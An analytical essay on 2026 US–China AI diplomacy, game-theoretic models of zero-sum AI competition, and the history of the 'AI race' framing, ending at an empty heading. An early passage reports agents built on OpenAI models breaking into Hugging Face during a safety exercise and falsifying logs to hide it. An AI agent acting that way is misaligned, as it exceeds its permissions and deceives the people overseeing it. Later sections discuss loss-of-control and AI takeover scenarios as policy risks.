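# US–China AI talks, zero-sum rivalry and the range of views inside China

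## The US–China talks on AI and what is in dispute

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each wants to be ahead. Their officials met once in Geneva, in May 2024, to discuss the dangers of the technology, but the talks then lapsed until 2026. Between May and November of that year, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line on which each government can warn the other of serious AI incidents. During the same months, the United States tightened its limits on the computer chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, and Trump said he meant to keep the American lead.

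People disagree about whether AI talks between rivals like the US and China make sense. Some see the contest as zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can benefit both. If they are right, an offer to cooperate on safety is either naive or a trick. Others think some AI dangers would harm both countries whichever one leads, and that the two governments can work together on those while competing in other areas.

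### Terms and starting positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, in the technical sense, means AI far beyond human ability. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its preferred name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of SI may not mean superhuman AI.

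Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Recent events have made this worry more concrete. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. The agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction, had reportedly tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

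Export controls require companies to get a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, or ban their sale abroad altogether. The United States applies them to the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. In November 2026 the strongest chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American firm Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the American side of the AI talks.

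*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 essay from Geopolitechs, collects several estimates of how far the United States is ahead of China in AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 around eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at roughly seven months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a gap of this sort makes any talk of cooperation harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

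Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks include only outside experts. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held Track 2 talks since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

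### From Geneva to Beijing

The first Track 1 talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions on their industry. No second round followed, but later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina counts this agreement as a result of the Geneva talks.

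Official talks then stalled. A few months after the Geneva meeting, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. Trump's second administration showed little enthusiasm for reviving the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, and for most of its first year or so the two governments' dealings over AI were mainly about chips. Think tanks, experts and companies kept talking throughout.

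A single model may explain what changed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, an American company, had built a system called Mythos and withheld it from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Geopolitechs essay compares its effect to that of the early nuclear crises, which frightened governments into negotiating. The essay presents this as a possibility and bases it mostly on timing, which does fit. On 24 April a US Treasury official told the press that AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met, and Bessent later said the talks were meant to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors.

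Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this the following week. On the American side, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on the way forward.

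The written American record is thinner. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed market access for more than 400 beef facilities, but does not mention AI. The omission may not mean much, since the White House addressed the document to workers, farmers and industry. Still, of the two governments' own summaries, only the Chinese one includes the agreement to talk about AI.

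### Washington: one agreement, two texts

Bessent had thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported in advance that they would be the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office. China's commerce ministry afterwards described them a little differently. Its spokesperson He Yadong said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, during its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). "First" here excludes the Geneva talks. The ministry's description also places AI, for now, inside the trade negotiations, with finance and commerce officials in charge of it.

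Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published its own summary of the results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet alongside the Chinese State Council's summary, whose AI item matches Xinhua's.

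| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

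Most of the differences are slight. "Established" is slightly stronger than an agreement to establish, and "by November" would have allowed an earlier date. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which suggests that both count the September session as the previous one. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had specified which events would call for a warning or what it would contain.

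The two governments disagree about what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and now says "super intelligence" instead. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* reported a separate statement in which the Chinese ministry said that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, and that the two sides should work toward consensus as the technology advances. The statement was polite but did not adopt the term, and Xinhua was still writing "AI" in November.

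The White House text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and the sentences otherwise match almost word for word. Nothing in either text indicates that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the technical sense of machines far beyond human ability, although the American name could suggest it.

Trump's remarks pointed to modest results. Before the summit he wrote that SI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi took a different tone at the White House, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to "stop our progress" and that he did not want to "integrate"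 the two countries' AI efforts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though the analysts it cites thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the speech.

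Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not import.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether their officials also held the working-level round that both governments had promised that month. English-language coverage of the summit describes no separate session on AI. By contrast, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that China's commerce ministry announced it. The lack of a similar report on AI is only weak evidence that the round did not take place, since officials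 may have met without saying so, or the two governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange.

News of the AI outcome in Shenzhen again came from a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contains this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Xinhua's account beside Bessent's. In the passage it quotes, Xi speaks of preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control" but does not mention armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent's is much more specific. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi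 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed.

Trump's statements that week leave his position unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the APEC summit, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two statements are consistent if he meant national rules in the first and international rules in the second, but he did not say so.

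The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to the Russian outlet AiF (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). On 4 December, Trump said only that Russia and China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek news site myportal.gr (*Τραμπ*).

### Two claims, and three meanings of escape

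The dispute over these talks is about two claims. The first is that the talks need not treat every gain for one country as a loss for the other. The second is that Chinese officials and scientists hold varied views, and that some of them treat AI risk as a problem outside great-power competition.

The claims support each other, but either could be true without the other. Two governments that cared only about winning might both still benefit from a warning line. Chinese scientists might sincerely fear losing control of AI even if no policymaker in Beijing listens to them.

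People who hope to "escape" the zero-sum framing use the word in at least three senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most ambitious hope is to end the rivalry. Xi came closest to expressing it in Washington, when he said the two countries should use each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. But in the same talks he also spoke of keeping competition within proper limits, which assumes that some will remain. *Xi-Trump Talks* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports both remarks. Brian Mast, chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, rejects the idea of ending the rivalry outright. In June 2026 he called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, in remarks reproduced in *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

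A more modest hope is that the two countries can work together on safety while remaining rivals. Bessent takes this view, and said the Shenzhen understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University agrees, and wants cooperation on narrow issues where the two countries plainly share the risks. Doubters think safety work can't be separated from the rivalry. Geopolitechs describes Chinese analysts who ask how they can trust American safety proposals while Washington tightens chip controls, since the proposals might be another way to hold China back. Trump expressed the same suspicion from the American side in his remark about China wanting to stop American progress. VOA reported that McGuire thinks dialogue could build some confidence, but suspects that September's limited results are already close to the most the two countries can achieve.

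It might also be possible to change how much each side minds being behind. Scholars of international relations use the term "relative gains" for how much a state cares about doing better than its rival, as distinct from doing well. If a state cares only about its lead, a deal that helps both countries equally is worth nothing to it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, expressed a similar hope after the Washington summit, when he said "fairness" between the two countries meant rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking unilateral absolute advantage. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times, reports his remarks, which were about the relationship as a whole and not AI in particular.

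Bessent rejects that hope. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, and in November he said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He could still want safety work kept separate from the race, because a government determined to stay ahead may still want to be told when a rival loses control of an AI system.

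## When AI competition is zero-sum and when both sides can gain

Strictly speaking, a contest is zero-sum when the two sides' payoffs add up to the same total in every possible outcome. Very little in international politics is zero-sum if the payoffs are things like wealth, safety or lives, since two countries can both be rich or both be in ruins. The contest becomes zero-sum when each government cares only about how far ahead of or behind its rival it is.

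A government that cares only about the gap between the United States and China has no reason to spend money preventing an AI disaster that would damage both equally, because the gap would stay the same. Probably no government thinks this way consistently, but even a fairly small concern for the gap is enough to change what a government should do.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented payoffs, two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each state values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times the other's. At k = 0, a state doesn't care how its rival does, and at k = 1 it cares only about the gap between their payoffs.

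| What a state does | Value at k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains, and so does the rival | 6 | 5.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Races alone | 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Races, and so does the rival | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Restrains alone | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −4 |

If the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 6 − 6k and racing is worth 5 − k, so restraint is better when k is below 0.2. If the rival races, restraint is worth 1 − 5k and racing is worth 2 − 2k, so racing is better whenever k is zero or more.

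Below k = 0.2, the states are in an assurance game. Each wants to match the other's choice, and both prefer joint restraint, so only doubt about the other side keeps them from it. Between 0.2 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. At k = 1, the two states' values add up to zero in every outcome. Joint restraint and joint racing are both worth 0 to each state, so neither can gain by negotiating a move from one to the other.

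The example also shows how much trust restraint requires. Let p be the probability one state assigns to the other restraining itself. Restraint gains 1 − 5k if the other restrains and loses 1 + 3k if it races, so restraint makes sense when p is at least (1 + 3k) / (2 − 2k). That threshold is 50% at k = 0, about 72% at k = 0.1, about 85% at k = 0.15, and 100% at k = 0.2. So a mild dislike of the rival's gains can prevent an agreement, even though only a stronger dislike would make agreement irrational. Public statements may affect both k, by showing how much a government minds being behind, and p, by making its restraint more or less believable.

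The 0.2 threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. If joint restraint were worth 10 to each state instead of 6, the game would remain an assurance game until k reached about 0.56. People who disagree about whether AI is "a zero-sum race" may therefore agree about how competitive the two governments are but disagree about how much they could gain from restraint.

### The relative-gains debate

Political scientists argued for much of the late 1980s and early 1990s about something very like k. Realists thought that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, makes states compete and discourages them from cooperating even where they have common interests. Liberal institutionalists agreed that anarchy was an obstacle but thought international institutions could help states overcome it. In 1988 Joseph Grieco defended the realist view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, arguing that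 the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy affects a state's willingness to cooperate. In the realist view, states' concern for relative gains, or who gains more, can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that when only two states are involved, concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation and gives a good reason to treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. This concern matters much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma before the states compared gains, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

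The invented example starts from an assurance game, so it belongs to Snidal's easier case, but its low threshold shows that cooperation may still be hard. His point about the number of states is harder to apply. The United States and China are two states far ahead of the rest, the situation in which relative gains do the most harm to cooperation. But other countries and many companies also build AI or benefit from it, and a government that refuses every deal that helps its main rival may lose ground to all of them.

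Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, had a more basic objection, according to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's critique of the whole debate. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or has many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market. The two camps in international relations instead assumed different aims for states and argued over which assumption was right, a question that observing states' behaviour could not settle. In 1994, Powell argued that the debate had confused effects with causes. How much a state cares about relative gains is an effect to be explained, and it depends on how dangerous the state's surroundings are.

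If Powell is right, k (how much a government minds its rival gaining more than it does) should be higher when the rival's gain could turn into a military threat. This suggests that Washington and Beijing may each have a high k for drone software and a low one for medical AI.

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is an exchange in which Grieco objects that Snidal relies on assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Grieco finds Powell's model constructive, but says it leaves out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

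*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* rejects the terms of the debate over absolute and relative gains. It argues that anything worth fighting over can be divided, and that more for one side then means less for the other, whatever their attitudes. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, India accepted less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed from the deal did not change the division. This is a useful correction for disputes over territory or market access, but it applies less well to a shared danger. Two governments can quarrel over who pays to prevent a catastrophe, and the less one pays, the more the other must, but both benefit from preventing it.

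### The security dilemma

Two states may end up competing even if neither wants an advantage. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and the first state feels less safe than before. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay on Jervis's article, calls the security dilemma the key to understanding how states with compatible goals still end up at war. The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong applies a version of the idea to AI.

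Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to ask when cooperation becomes more likely, and his conditions match the numbers in the example above. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm (the lone restrainer's 1) and exploiting the other side brings little gain (the lone racer's 5). It is also more likely when mutual cooperation is worth a lot (the 6), mutual non-cooperation does both sides a lot of harm (the 2), and each side expects the other to cooperate (p).

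He added two conditions about weapons. The dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack. It also eases when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one, because a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Together, these conditions give four possible worlds, and the worst is where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an attacker's preparations from a defender's.

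AI may be close to that worst case, at least in cyber security. A model that finds software flaws does so equally well for someone who wants to repair them or exploit them, so a rival government can infer little about intentions from the model's existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to measure than missiles and aircraft, which satellites can photograph, because tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead, or that it is about to fall behind. It is less clear whether AI favours attack overall. Some analysts expect it to help attackers design biological weapons, while others expect countermeasures to keep up.

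### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams give up when each wants to build a powerful AI first. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

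A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, which is total safety. If each knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk to compensate. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead divided by e, again up to a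 maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Putting two teams into the formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
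| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every column, except where the risk is already zero. A higher µ does too, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know the least. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains little from taking slightly more risk, while a leader who can see a rival just behind has a clear reason to do so. Either of the other two columns can be the safer one, as the second row shows.

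In the model, the race is safer when teams know less about each other's capabilities. American and Chinese laboratories already know something about theirs, since public estimates put China seven or eight months behind, and a small lead is dangerous when every team can see it. The model's result would apply to talks that revealed exactly how close the follower was. It does not apply to talks in which a government learns how to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour, or hears that a rival's system has escaped control. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which is one of the ways they suggest to lower enmity.

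Adding competitors raises the risk in the model, which contrasts with Snidal's point that more participants may make states less anxious about any one partner's gains. With five teams instead of two, at µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk rises from 0% to 60% when nobody knows any team's capability, and from 42% to 67% when everyone knows every team's capability. This is because more teams racing for a single prize make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. If the real teams are companies, an agreement between two governments would have to bind several of them on each side. The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and no chance to negotiate along the way, so its percentages show the direction of effects and are not forecasts.

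### Five issues, sorted

"AI competition" covers several contests at once, and they have different structures.

Market share is zero-sum because the shares have to add up to 100%, but revenue is not, because a company with a smaller share of a larger market may earn more. When a Chinese firm buys an American chip under licence, both buyer and seller gain. Opponents in Washington object to such sales mainly because the chips could later add to China's power.

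**Military advantage** is also zero-sum by definition, since two armies cannot each be stronger than the other. But states usually want strength in order to be secure, and competing for it can leave both less secure. This security dilemma resembles either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much each side fears the other's gains. A limit on weapons could make both safer, but each would be tempted to cheat.

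**Misuse by non-state actors** is mostly a shared problem. A terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen endangers people in both countries, whichever country leads in AI. That is why Bessent could say that one purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models away from such groups. A government might refuse to cooperate only if it expected the group to harm nobody but its rival, and a contagious disease is unlikely to stay in one country. The disagreement is over how to prevent misuse, because any control on who may use a model will burden some companies more than others.

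Rival states have an almost purely common interest in knowing how to prevent **loss of control** of AI systems. "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI [artificial superintelligence]," Rendall and colleagues write. They point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods makes it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first will know how to control it, and a state can begin without waiting for a treaty. However, a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army. Joint restraint in AI development is an assurance game at best, because a state that slows down alone may fall behind and still suffer the disaster if a rival loses control.

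**Accidental escalation** is nearly as clear a case of common interest, because by definition neither side wanted the war. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could start one. Automated weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack has already compromised its systems. Each side might also misjudge the balance of power and expect to win. The incident channel and the reported Shenzhen understanding on military decisions both address dangers like these. Even so, each government has a private reason to keep some of the things that make accidents likely, such as secret access to the other's networks. A state that thinks it is losing ground may want automated retaliation because it is fast. The Soviet Union built such a system, known as the "dead hand".

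### If one side could win outright

This sorting assumes that the rivalry continues and that neither side can decisively defeat the other. The best argument for treating AI as zero-sum rejects that assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this argument the "dominance doctrine" and compiles it from its supporters' writings. The argument begins with AI systems that can do most AI research themselves. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, and a lead of a few months grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses its advantage to build weapons, such as missile defences that stop nuclear retaliation or cyberattacks that disable it. Finally, it can shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, with little harm to itself, and keep its position indefinitely.

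If that happens, most of the reasons for cooperation disappear. A deal that speeds up both countries equally still helps whichever is ahead to reach the threshold first, and joint restraint only delays one side's victory. The two sides also can't rely on dealing with each other again, so there may be no second round in which to punish a cheat. In the standard classroom version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate over three rounds lose 3 each, and two who betray each other lose 15 each, so cooperation seems better. But as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes, a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

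This argument does not depend on ill will. In the invented example, k = 0 means that neither state minds the other's success. If a state that races alone now gains 10 instead of 5, and a state that holds back alone ends up at −8 because it is at the winner's mercy, then racing is better whatever the other side does. The larger prize has the same effect here as a high k had before.

The steps in this argument are open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before it becomes decisive. New weapons also take time to procure and produce, however clever their designer. And a rival that believed it was about to lose everything might attack first. Any of these would leave the leader well short of dominance, and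 a contest for a temporary lead is much less zero-sum.

The more important reply is that even if the claims about speed and power are right, the winner might not be in control of the superintelligence it builds. Amadori and colleagues identify the belief that operators could keep a superintelligence under control as central to the dominance doctrine. People who fear extinction largely agree with the doctrine's supporters about how fast AI will develop, but disagree with them about control. If the winner loses control, neither side gains anything.

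Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this outcome more likely. It leaves less time, money and people for working out how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. It also tempts programmers to loosen restraints and makes rivals less willing to do safety research together. A developer may even win the race because it is careless about safety.

In defense of racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of its advantage to work on safety. The Armstrong model partly supports this argument, since a leader in the model takes fewer risks when its lead is large. But the United States would need both a large lead and the willingness to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would be willing, and they think Aschenbrenner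 assumes too easily that China would wait quietly in the meantime.

The reply can be added to the example by assuming that whenever at least one state races, both lose a further 6 on average because control might fail. Racing alone is now worth 4 and joint restraint is still worth 6, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again. Any shared loss above 4 would have the same effect. Fear of losing control therefore gives both governments a reason to want joint restraint, but it gives neither a reason to go first, because a state that holds back while its rival races still faces both the disaster and defeat. On these numbers, a state needs to be about 83% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

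Fear of losing control of AI also works only on governments that feel it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to keep treating superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. They see one benefit in that complacency, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is unlikely to start a war to stop someone else from building it.

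## How the story of an AI race took hold, and whether China's plans fit it

How much risk a government will accept to stay ahead depends on what it thinks its rival is doing. Since 2017, many people in Washington have thought that China is racing the United States for a decisive lead in AI, and that any policy should be judged by whether it helps America win. This race framing began with a Chinese planning document. Over the next eight years, Americans used the framing to argue for research money, military contracts and lighter rules for American companies, and for both restricting and expanding chip sales.

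### The plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Less than two weeks later, four specialists published the whole text in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

The plan is openly competitive. In it, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition", says China must build a first-mover advantage, and wants civilian and military users to share research results with each other. It also lists what China lacked at the time, including original work on basic theory, high-end chips and enough top researchers. In a passage on risk, it tells officials to keep AI development safe, reliable and controllable. Many of the targets are for the size of the industry. The core AI business, for example, was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030.

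American readers paid most attention to the dates. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, summarized the timetable in a speech in Washington. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes his summary, which can be compared with the translation.

| Date | The plan, in translation | Schmidt's summary |
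|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "in step with globally advanced levels" | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | China as "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate the industries" |

His first line is fair. In the second, he leaves out the word "some", which turns success in certain fields into overall superiority. The third is more accurate, since the State Council clearly wanted first place by 2030, but a country can be the main centre of innovation without dominating every industry that uses the results.

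Other readers made the same slip. A month later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that hosted the speech, published a commentary saying China had announced that "it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025" (CNAS, *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, 2017). The early date had also appeared in the Chinese press. The day after the plan came out, the business outlet Caixin told its English readers that China wanted to be "a world leader in AI by 2025" (Caixin Global, *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025*, 2017). The translators were more careful and put "lead" in quotation marks in the title of their analysis, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (DigiChina, 2017). The following February, one of them, Paul Triolo, co-wrote *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich,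 2018), which called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" and noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. On that account, the plan was partly the state's attempt to catch up with its own companies.

Each country's success alarmed the other. In China, the alarm came when a program from DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Schmidt's company, Google, won at the board game Go. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, drawing on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, describes that victory as China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the first Soviet satellite gave Americans. According to Lee, Xi responded by setting the targets. Schmidt then told his Washington audience that because of those targets, the United States needed a Sputnik moment of its own, according to Military Times (2017).

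### From research budgets to chip controls

Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race" because he thought it wrong, or at least too narrow, to define AI as a weapon. In 2017 he wanted money for basic research, which Trump's budget request would have cut by $4.3 billion, and an immigration policy that let foreign computer scientists into the country. Other people soon used the same warning for different purposes.

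The fullest history of those uses is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. By 2020 the argument was being used against antitrust law. Will Hurd, a Republican congressman, said that breaking up great American companies was no way to out-compete China, and Schmidt agreed, as Vanian (2020) reported in Fortune. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, found the argument in debates over antitrust and data privacy and in requests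 for state support, and judged that it had grown from an occasional talking point into an institutional position.

The claim that China was racing toward AGI in particular is nearly as old. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the story was a sales pitch.

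In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by Schmidt with many members from industry, gave the framing official standing. The commissioners warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". They recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

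The Biden administration followed with chip controls in October 2022, sharply limiting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer says fear of a Chinese lead in AGI was part of the motive. Its evidence is mainly the backgrounds of the people who worked on the policy. Jason Matheny, for instance, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked on Schmidt's commission before he joined the White House. This shows that some of the policy's designers had thought about AGI, but not that AGI motivated the controls. The controls also came out a month before ChatGPT, and by Transformer's own account, three ideas became popular together in Washington only after ChatGPT: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,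 proposed what Rendall and colleagues quote as "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, also promoted these ideas. It funded work at two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government offices. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, according to a disclosure in the article.

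### One slogan and opposite policies

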